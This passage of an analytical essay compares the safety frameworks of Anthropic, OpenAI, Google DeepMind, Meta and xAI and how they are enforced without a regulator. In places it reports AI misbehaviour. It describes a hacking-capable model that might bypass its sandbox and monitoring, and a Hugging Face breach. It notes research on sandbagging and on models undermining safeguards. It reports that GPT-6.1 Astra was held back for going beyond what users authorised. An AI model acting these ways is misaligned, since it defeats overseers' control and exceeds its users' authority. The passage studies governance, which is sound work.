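Some critics read the footnote as an admission of failure. Anthropic had built a model that it considered too dangerous to sell, but its policy for dangerous models played no part in the decision not to sell it. On this reading, version 3 of the policy restricts very little in practice, and the public depended on the managers' caution.

The more charitable reading is that Anthropic never meant the policy to cover this danger. The company reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A wave of attacks on banks and hospitals could be terrible without reaching that level. Anthropic also describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety. It assessed the catastrophic risks under the policy, found them low, and then used its judgement about a danger outside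 the policy.

The company's documents give some support to both explanations. The system card's introduction attributes the decision "largely" to cyber abilities, but its abstract gives the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason. If Anthropic was also worried about the model's general ability, that worry overlaps with what the policy is for, though the abstract may just be loosely worded. On the other side, Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before staff started using Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore probably did not design version 3 to let this model through, although it could still have added a cyber threshold late in the drafting.

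The drafts would be the best evidence. If the drafters considered a threshold for cyberattacks and rejected it because they thought the harm too limited, the charitable reading is more plausible. If they rejected it because it might block a model they wanted to sell, the critics are right. Minutes of the April decision would also help, especially if somebody argued for a general release, because they would record the objections and whether anyone appealed to the policy.

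Outsiders could try a different check by applying version 2.2, the policy in force until February, which Anthropic keeps online, to Mythos Preview. If the old rules would have stopped a general release, the rewrite removed a barrier. The answer would be uncertain, because Anthropic no longer organises its system cards around whether a model needs a particular level of safeguards.

The two readings are more compatible than they look. Anthropic hadn't written its policy to cover cyberattacks, so the policy didn't stop the release. The dispute is about whether leaving cyberattacks out was a mistake. Anthropic has revised the policy three times without including a cyber threshold, which suggests that it doesn't think the omission was a mistake.

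### Freedom in both directions

The main objection to relying on judgement is that a company can stop being more careful than its rules require whenever it chooses. Anthropic chose both to withhold Mythos Preview in April and to put a model of the same class on general sale in June. It strengthened the safeguards before the June release, but nothing in the Responsible Scaling Policy would have stopped it from launching with weaker protection against cyberattacks.

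One reply is that every company has this freedom. No safety policy forbids extra caution, so any company, whether its rules are strict or loose, can do more than they require and later stop. That seems right, and it means the objection is about where the rules set the minimum. Outsiders can plan around that minimum, as the bank could with Alder's rule, but anything above it lasts only as long as the people in charge want it and can afford it. When Anthropic dropped its broader pledge to pause, it lowered the minimum and made more of its caution optional.

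Karnofsky answers that the old minimum was always weaker than it looked, because a company facing a ruinous requirement would rewrite the requirement. Anthropic's record offers some support. In 2025 it met the ASL-3 requirements at what it calls reasonable cost, but it rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, whose requirements looked far more expensive. From these two cases, it seems that a company will keep its own rule unless the cost of following it becomes unbearable, in which case it will change the rule.

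Such rules can still be useful. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's defences against misuse for biological weapons would be weaker without the policy, because building them took cooperation from many teams with other priorities. A written requirement gave those teams a shared goal. If the company had relied only on the chief executive's judgement, he might have reached the same view of the danger, but the safeguards might still have been worse.

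The November delay is another test. Anthropic may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to HuffPost Greece, but it can also decide that it is satisfied. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block releases, Mathur reports. That fits the collective-action argument, because a regulator could stop Rival as well as Careful. It would also mean Anthropic could no longer lift every restriction on its own judgement.

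## What developers' own frameworks require and what they leave open

Until regulators have that power, a developer's own framework sets most of the limits on what it may release. Some clauses in these frameworks are much more binding than others. A firm duty requires a result, such as having a certain safeguard in place. A procedural duty requires a step, such as publishing a report, whatever the report concludes. A public goal is a target that the company announces but may miss. The framework leaves everything else to be decided when the question arises.

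A clause's wording does not reliably show whether it is a firm commitment. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a table of plans for each capability threshold. In one entry, which begins "We will", Anthropic promises to complete "moonshot" research projects on security. According to a footnote, the table only summarises commitments from elsewhere, and the moonshot projects come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets. Anthropic writes in the introduction that these targets "are not hard commitments".

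### Anthropic's duties, reports and goals

Anthropic's firmest duties concern chemical and biological weapons. Regardless of what its competitors do, it must keep its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections or replace them with something at least as robust. These protections include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users only, bounties for finding jailbreaks, and security controls against model theft. For novel weapons, Anthropic must apply equally strong protections to a wider set of uses.

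These duties specify the safeguards, but the remaining risk can still change. It could rise if attackers find better ways around the classifiers or the models they protect become more dangerous, and Anthropic would still have kept its commitments. Anthropic also expects to keep the risk low, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

Most of the other binding clauses are procedural. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones it judges significantly riskier than those in earlier reports. The report describes the position on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, so a report published on 1 March could omit a model that staff began using on 5 February. If Anthropic launches a significantly more capable model, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks without waiting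 for the next report. For an internal model, it must do so within 30 days of its own determination that the model significantly raises the risk.

Internal experts at Anthropic draft each Risk Report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. Under version 2.2 of the policy, in force until February 2026, Anthropic had to share a decision to deploy with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward". Version 3.4 requires only that the two officers inform them promptly after approving the report, so the board no longer has a guaranteed chance to object before a launch.

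The board and the trust have a veto only when marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead. When Anthropic relies on that argument while judging the industry's overall risk to be high, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what good it would do by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so has a say in whether marginal risk played a major role and whether the officer's own decision needs approval.

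One clause requires Anthropic, after describing a safeguard in a Risk Report, either to keep its practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy departures, usually in the next report. If a report said that two people must approve any access to a model's weights, and a team dropped the second approval for a month, Anthropic could satisfy the clause by reporting the lapse a few months later. Anthropic also says it should try hard to stop lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, but outsiders would learn of a change only after it had happened.

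The Roadmap contains the public goals. The most ambitious, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", is to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training data that conflicts with its published principles. Anthropic sets these goals and grades itself on them. In April 2026, it reported on its policy updates page that it had met two and had replaced one, the launch of the moonshot projects, with more detailed targets. It promises to try not to lower goals merely because it can't reach them. Williams and Freund think it could have promised more without much added burden, such as minimum staffing or spending for the safety goals, or board approval for any model above a certain level of ability.

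The policy doesn't specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. Anthropic says it can't yet do so. It recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, but concedes that they may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. It thinks third parties should eventually judge these arguments, though for now it judges its own.

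### What became of the pledge to pause

In version 2.2, Anthropic called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It also set out what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as having a weaker model answer questions in one field.
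2. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer one below the threshold instead.
3. If it couldn't protect the model's weights, it would delete them.
4. It would pause the training of any model of equal or greater ability until the security standard was in place.

Anthropic expected to need the second and third steps only rarely. The first step is much like what it later did with Fable 5, which routes cybersecurity questions to an older model.

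The pledge had an exception from the start, which later became broader. According to Williams and Freund, the first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. By version 2.2, footnote 17 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

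Version 3.0 removed the pledge because Anthropic had concluded that pausing alone might do more harm than good. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but stronger ones, such as security that could stop a state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors lagged behind, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and promises to raise them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

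Version 3.4 has no equivalent of version 2.2's steps for withdrawing a model. Suppose somebody finds a universal jailbreak for the classifiers that block questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic can't repair the classifiers for two months. Under version 2.2, it would have had to find an equally good substitute or take the model down. Under version 3.4, it would breach its duty to maintain the classifiers, but the policy doesn't specify what must happen next. Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause in such a case.

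Two promises to delay remain, both limited to "highly capable" models. One applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, and the other when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the danger. If Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, neither promise applies when even one of these competitors is careless, or when Anthropic can't tell. If it had four such competitors and a 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each, and those chances were independent, it would have strong evidence about all four only 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Neither promise is therefore likely to apply in most cases. In those cases Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause, which leaves the decision to its judgement.

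Version 2.2 also offers a rough check on whether the rewrite removed a barrier to releasing Mythos Preview. It had no cyber threshold either, but it did list cyber operations, including the discovery of new zero-day exploits, as a danger under continuing assessment. For models with advanced cyber abilities, Anthropic said it would consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments". Project Glasswing closely resembles that description, but the policy only committed Anthropic to considering such measures. Version 3.0 dropped the entry on cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the change, and suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect cyberattacks to cause a catastrophe.

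Biology might have been a bigger obstacle to a general release than hacking. Version 2.2 had a threshold for models that give substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed it unless the company could make a convincing case otherwise. In April 2026 Anthropic concluded, with substantial uncertainty, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the newer threshold for novel weapons. If that uncertainty had prevented a convincing case under the old rules, Anthropic would have needed ASL-4 safeguards, which it had never defined. It would then have had to define and build them, keep the model back, or amend the policy. The two thresholds are worded differently, so the 2026 conclusion shows only that the old policy might have blocked a general release.

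### Anthropic's automated-research threshold in numbers

Both remaining promises to delay depend on the threshold for automated research, because only a model that crosses it counts as highly capable. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and the automation of research is probably one of the reasons.

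Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an "effective scale-up", the growth in computing power multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. If each grows 3-fold in a year, the scale-up is 9-fold, and two such years give 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so the threshold is an 81-fold scale-up in one year, not 18-fold.

For a yearly scale-up S and a baseline B, the rate relative to the baseline is log S ÷ log B. With a baseline of 9, the formula gives these results:

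| Scale-up in one year | Rate compared with baseline | Months needed for a normal year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 1.0 | 12 |
| 18-fold | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| 27-fold | 1.5 | 8 |
| 81-fold | 2.0 | 6 |

A 27-fold gain in a year is three times the usual 9-fold gain, but it is only 1.5 times the baseline rate of progress, because 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5. Anthropic could have such a year without meeting its definition of dramatic acceleration.

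The result also depends heavily on the baseline, and the 9-fold figure is only an example. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that progress from 2018 to 2024 had averaged 35-fold a year: 4.2 from computing power, 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from improvements made after the main training. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, or 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. On this baseline, an 81-fold year is only 1.2 times the normal rate. Anthropic called the factor of 3 an informal estimate. A true figure of 2 would lower the threshold to about 550, and 4 would raise it to about 2,200. Version 3.4 has no fixed number. Progress must be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.

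Even with a perfect measurement, Anthropic would still have to judge what caused the acceleration. Suppose that in a year of 81-fold progress, computing power grew 9-fold and algorithms improved 9-fold, compared with 3-fold each at baseline. Half of the acceleration came from extra computing power. If the company got that by buying more chips, AI can account for at most the other half, and for less if the company also hired many more researchers. The threshold requires only that it is "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation. "Plausible" is a weak requirement, "substantially attributable" has no number attached, and nobody can rerun the year without the AI tools. Two honest officers could therefore agree on the figure of 81 and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

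In July, Anthropic settled a disputed hypothetical case, in which progress would have slowed to 3-fold a year without AI but AI tools kept it at 9-fold. AI has doubled the rate compared with what would have happened, but the observed rate is no faster than before. Anthropic says this would not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and the slowdown from other causes might continue to cancel the gains. The reasoning is sensible, but it means that AI could account for half of progress without triggering either promise to delay.

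Anthropic now admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In version 3.0, it described a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the pace of total progress. OpenAI sets a higher bar for its Critical level in this area. A model reaches it by acting as a superhuman research scientist, or by sustaining, for several months, a pace that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline, progress at five times the normal rate for a full year would amount to a 59,049-fold scale-up.

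### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework restricts release more firmly than Anthropic's. OpenAI may not release a model at the High or Critical level until it finds the model's safeguards sufficient. But the test of sufficiency is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and OpenAI both wrote it and applies it.

Cybersecurity is one of three subjects with these levels, alongside biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is Critical if it can discover zero-day exploits unaided, which earned Astra its rating, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI said in 2025 that High models needed safeguards even inside the company, because a model that was good at hacking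 and could work alone for long periods might bypass its sandbox and monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. The breach of Hugging Face in 2026 was a case of this kind.

OpenAI's framework sets levels for a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Dangers that don't meet all these criteria go into "Research Categories", which OpenAI promises to study further and, in some cases, respond to. These include deliberate underperformance on tests ("sandbagging") and attempts by a model to undermine its own safeguards. OpenAI says it will publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for each major deployment. Outside testing happens only when OpenAI thinks a launch warrants it and suitable testers are available.

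The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause permits weaker safeguards but never their removal, so it is narrower than Fortune (2025) suggested in reporting it as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The main rule already allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough, whether or not a rival has released one.

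Two companies that both obeyed this clause could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay safer than the other. Both could still lower their safeguards towards the level of a third company that had no such clause. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may also consider competitors when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, since one factor is the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI might therefore judge its existing safeguards sufficient because a rival was careless, without formally lowering its requirements and so without making the public announcement.

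Fortune also reported that OpenAI had earlier promised not to release any model with more than a medium risk. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium", saying they had played no part in how it ran the process.

The changes OpenAI announced in August and September 2026 mostly concern safeguards during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might be Critical as its reasons for strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks, isolated its test environments more thoroughly and monitored its agents more closely. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

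### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first applied its rule for the Critical level to GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the 7 August warning that the model might be Critical was based on several days of tests and expert opinion. The company released the model on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model it has broadly deployed.

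OpenAI restricted the release by limiting access to the most powerful cyber tools and giving everyone else a more closely guarded version, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The safeguards are meant to stop malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI warned that they would sometimes mistake legitimate work for an attack, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might then have to review the flagged action, but if the model was being used through OpenAI's developer interface, the safeguards would stop the task.

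Both a rule and a judgement shaped this decision. Once OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical, its framework prohibited releasing the model with weak safeguards. An equally honest replacement for the chief executive would have faced the same limit, but could reasonably have decided that the new safeguards needed another month of testing, or that only the vetted organisations should have the model. OpenAI's leaders used weak discretion in Dworkin's sense when they decided that the safeguards were sufficient, because they had a standard to apply and could have applied it wrongly.

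The August pause is harder to classify. OpenAI had not rated Astra Critical, so its promise to halt development until it had specified safeguards for that level did not yet apply. But OpenAI also says that models it forecasts to be Critical need extra safeguards during development. A pause to put stricter controls in place fits that clause well, though OpenAI had to judge how likely a Critical rating was and how much work to stop. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework would have left less room for judgement, because under it a model counted as over the threshold unless the company could show otherwise.

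Under the halt clause, OpenAI had no duty to halt when it confirmed the rating if it had specified its Critical standard by 1 September. Otherwise, further work on Astra would have broken the framework. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. A dated copy of the standard would show whether OpenAI followed its own rule, but not whether the standard was high enough.

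Under OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's Mythos Preview would have been rated at least High because of its hacking abilities. The framework would then have forbidden a release without strong safeguards, while allowing access for a group of trusted organisations. The public might have seen the same outcome as in April, but the restrictions would have been mandatory under the framework. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so it would not have required OpenAI to restrict Astra because of its hacking abilities.

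### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra later in September, citing the model's behaviour, including its tendency to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain's remark about "the bar" suggests that OpenAI had some standard in mind, but she didn't link it to the Preparedness Framework in her statement.

The framework could have required the decision. Under its terms, OpenAI must show that a model with High or Critical abilities is safe from misalignment as well as misuse, and it may do so by arguing that the model consistently follows instructions, even vague ones. GPT-6.1 Astra probably had Critical abilities, since it succeeded a model that did. If OpenAI had relied on the argument about instructions and the model's tests had undermined it, the framework would have forbidden release until the company found another adequate safeguard, such as closer monitoring.

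OpenAI seems more likely to have made a judgement than to have followed a rule. Its framework covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, and ignoring the limits of a task is a serious fault in a product even when it couldn't cause that much harm. The trade-off that Jain described, between keeping within scope and persisting with hard tasks, also sounds more like a decision about quality than the application of a threshold. The Safeguards Report would show which explanation is right. If the advisory group found that the remaining risk of severe harm was too high, OpenAI was following a rule when it stopped the release. If the group found the safeguards sufficient and the leadership still decided against release, OpenAI chose to be more careful than its framework required, as Anthropic had in April.

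### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might resist human control. Early-warning tests are meant to flag a model before it reaches one of these levels. When a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The company extended this review to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities.

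DeepMind's approach is close to OpenAI's. If a model crosses DeepMind's cyber threshold, its release depends on an internal finding that the safeguards are good enough. DeepMind's position on competitors is closer to Anthropic's. In February 2025, a year before Anthropic's rewrite, DeepMind described some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted them.

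| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Google DeepMind, third version (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm duties** | Maintain present safeguards against chemical and biological misuse; delay highly capable models in two situations that depend on competitors | Sufficient safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical | No general release past a critical level without an adequate safety case |
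| **Duties of procedure** | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; board and trust approval if marginal risk plays a major role | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports; review by the Safety Advisory Group | Early-warning tests; internal review of safety cases |
| **Public goals** | Frontier Safety Roadmap | Better tests for the Research Categories | Sharing information with governments about serious unmitigated risks |
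| **Left open** | What counts as a strong argument; whether to pause in other situations | When safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk | When a safety case is adequate |
| **Cyber threshold** | None | High and Critical | Yes |

In its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack and the company couldn't reduce the risk. At the next risk level down, Meta would withhold the model until it had reduced the risk to moderate. The word "uniquely" narrows the first commitment. Even without a separate clause about competitors, Meta's model no longer meets the condition once another company has released a model that makes the same attack possible.

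xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went furthest towards rules that an outsider could check. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it set numerical conditions for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden requests, and it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the second test. But a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, so the condition is easy to verify and gives little assurance that the model is honest.

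## How voluntary frameworks are enforced without a regulator

Enforcing a rule requires detecting a possible breach, ruling on whether it occurred and imposing a consequence. With a speed limit, a camera detects the speeding, a court rules on it and a fine is the consequence. A voluntary framework has no court, and the people who know about a breach often can't act on it. An outsider who catches an xAI model failing the company's test for lying can't take the model off the market. An engineer may see that a test was skipped but have no power over the launch, while a powerful investor may never hear about the test.

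| Mechanism | Detection | Finding of breach | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer | Staff reports and own checks | Yes, as interpreter of the policy | Corrective action |
| Board, trust or safety committee | Mostly what managers pass on | Yes | Can overrule or replace managers |
| Staff reports | Strong | No | No |
| Annual outside review | Procedure only | Procedure only | None specified |
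| Press and researchers | Public conduct and leaks | Opinion only | Embarrassment |
| Departures and open letters | Strong, but often late | Opinion only | Lost staff and reputation |
| Customers and investors | Weak | No | Lost money |
| Rival firms | Some, through testing | No | Competition for staff and customers |

### Inside the company

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can provide all three parts for a minor breach, because the job includes handling reports of violations and checking major contracts against the policy. But the officer may have to investigate a release they helped approve. Anthropic partly addresses this conflict by letting staff report to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. Complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member.

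If a test engineer at Anthropic learns that a team skipped a required analysis of a new internal model, she can report it anonymously or under her own name. Anthropic must then investigate promptly, correct the fault if the report proves true, and record its findings. The board hears about all such reports every quarter, including those the company couldn't substantiate. If a report is true and the safety risk is material, Anthropic must tell the board promptly. It "may" also tell the public but doesn't have to, so outsiders might not know about breaches the company has confirmed.

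Anthropic promises that people who report possible violations will be protected from retaliation. In March 2026 it published a revised reporting policy, in internal use since February, with more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route may matter because many clauses are vague, and an employee who isn't sure that "significantly" covers what she saw may prefer asking a question to making an accusation. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Still, these are an employer's promises about its own behaviour. American whistleblower law has traditionally protected reports of illegal conduct, and breaching a voluntary policy usually isn't illegal.

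Staff can only report what they know about. Until July, everyone at Anthropic with regular clearance was supposed to receive the full Risk Report. Now at least 200 employees get the full text and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because the company is growing and some of the material is very sensitive. That is believable, but fewer people can now compare the whole report with what they see at work.

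Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can impose heavier consequences. The company designed the trust to choose a majority of its directors. Since April 2026 the trust has also had the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. However, the company provides the trust's regular briefings, so the trust gets much of its information from the managers it is supposed to check. OpenAI's equivalent is its board's Safety and Security Committee. In September 2024 the company said the committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could delay a launch until safety concerns were resolved.

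A board's formal powers can be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. OpenAI published its first safety framework a month later, so the dispute wasn't about one, but any director considering blocking a valuable launch will probably remember the outcome.

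Even good detection achieves little if managers don't act on the warnings. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach. Executives had asked for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without adequate security checks. If that account is right, OpenAI had no mechanism to ensure that staff warnings were acted on.

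Anthropic also commissions a third party, roughly once a year, to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time and reached the board even if they thought its conclusion was badly wrong. The policy sets no penalty for a bad result and doesn't require Anthropic to publish the review.

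### Pressure from outside

Public criticism works best when the facts are plain and the problem is easy to fix. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox, based on a leak, that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman apologised, OpenAI admitted that the practice was wrong, and the embarrassment was enough to make the company drop the terms within days.

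OpenAI made a more expensive promise in 2023, when it said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got it. By then Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had resigned and written publicly that safety had come second to products, and OpenAI had disbanded the team. OpenAI received some bad press, but this didn't lead it to give the team the computing power.

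Resignations like Leike's expose problems, but they also remove the people most likely to notice the next one. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024 by thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Anthropic's present channels meet part of this request, since they are anonymous and can reach a director, but they don't extend outside the company.

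Customers and investors can hurt a developer financially, but they often have little reason to. A bank will leave a supplier whose service keeps failing, but probably not one that published a safety report two weeks late. Much of the harm these frameworks cover would fall on people who never bought the product. Investors have somewhat more reason to care about lawsuits. Before Anthropic went public, it warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, according to a Reuters report that Duball cites. But investors who want fewer lawsuits may also want faster launches, and the OpenAI episode of 2023 suggests that financial interests can work against enforcers.

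Rival firms know how to look for weaknesses in each other's models. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 that led to the Commerce Department's order, so a competitor's testing can matter a great deal when a government acts on it. When no government acts, rivals mostly influence each other by example. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Altman promised to match it. Anthropic has also committed to making a "significant effort" to equal any clearly better safeguard that a competitor adopts at a cost Anthropic could match, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

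Antitrust law limits how far competitors can police one another. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development. If the leading firms agreed to shun a competitor for breaking its safety framework, they would probably face similar suits.

### Lapses on the record

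Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy, published in October 2024, is the best example of a developer identifying its own departures from its framework. Besides the late tests and the missing techniques for drawing out a model's ability, the review reported two more departures. Anthropic had replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous clause could be read as requiring an update. In one subject, it had not designed its tests to show that the model was below the danger level by the required safety margin, equivalent to a sixfold scale-up.

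An outsider would have struggled to find any of these. But Anthropic dealt with the last two partly by changing the rule, as it did with the testing interval. It removed the ambiguity and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. It also began to track which techniques were missing. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. Dropping the sixfold margin is defensible, since nobody could measure it with confidence. But a company that finds the breach and also rewrites the rule can make its future record look better without behaving differently.

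Outsiders found most of the lapses at other developers. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation, called a model card, about three weeks later. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new releases. Google said the first release was experimental. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of also breaking its Seoul commitments, but they had no power to penalise it.

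xAI missed a deadline that it had set for itself. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the date had passed. The final framework appeared in August, about three months late, and xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, in the meantime.

### The Mythos risk discussion

The most detailed public argument about a possible breach concerns Anthropic's publication dates. A critic set it out in an online post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was in force until 2 April 2026, required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its last Risk Report in two situations:

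- when it chose to "publicly deploy" a model that it had determined was "significantly more capable" than those in the report, with no period of grace;
- within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, 42 days later, when it announced Project Glasswing. In the announcement it said that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

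The critic thinks the rule on public deployment gives the stronger case. Anthropic accepted that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than its predecessor. It also appeared to treat the April release, which gave more than 40 additional organisations access, as triggering the duty. If so, the critic sees no principled reason why giving the model to the launch partners some weeks earlier didn't trigger it too. Those partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, where a misbehaving model could have done a lot of damage.

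Anthropic could answer that the larger April release was a public deployment but the small research programme wasn't. It could also argue that neither was public, since no ordinary customer could buy the model, and that it therefore published in April without having to. That defence fits badly with the system card, where the company described the duty as applying if it should "release" such a model. The policy didn't define "publicly deploy", so nobody can settle the matter from the text alone. Google's argument over Gemini depended on much the same gap.

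The critic is less confident about the 30-day rule. The period started when Anthropic determined that the internal model posed the extra risk, and the policy set no deadline for that determination. Anthropic was late if it made the determination before 8 March, but it did not state in its April documents whether it had made one. It did find that the risk from misalignment was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Whether that was enough to start the period depends on what the word "significant" describes. A large increase from a tiny risk could qualify if the word describes the increase over earlier models, but a very low risk could not if it describes the risk itself. The critic also asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, and thought it inferred a breach too quickly.

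Anthropic has since changed the rules on these separate analyses, in version 3.3 of the policy, dated 26 May. The text now in force covers internal models whose risks "significantly exceed" those of every model that Anthropic has analysed publicly, so "significantly" now clearly describes the increase. The duty for internal models has also narrowed to cover only misalignment and automated research. The 30 days still run from the company's own determination, and the policy still does not define "publicly deploy". Anthropic did not link the changes to the dispute and may have had other reasons for them.

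The critic doubts that a few weeks' delay made much difference to the risk of catastrophe, and cares more about whether Anthropic can follow a checklist. That seems right. A late document did not make Mythos Preview more dangerous, but deadlines are among the few duties in the policy that an outsider can check. Even so, the critic could conclude only "probably" for one rule and "unclear" for the other. The annual procedural review could be more conclusive, because the reviewer could ask Anthropic when it made its determination.

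### Scoring companies against their promises

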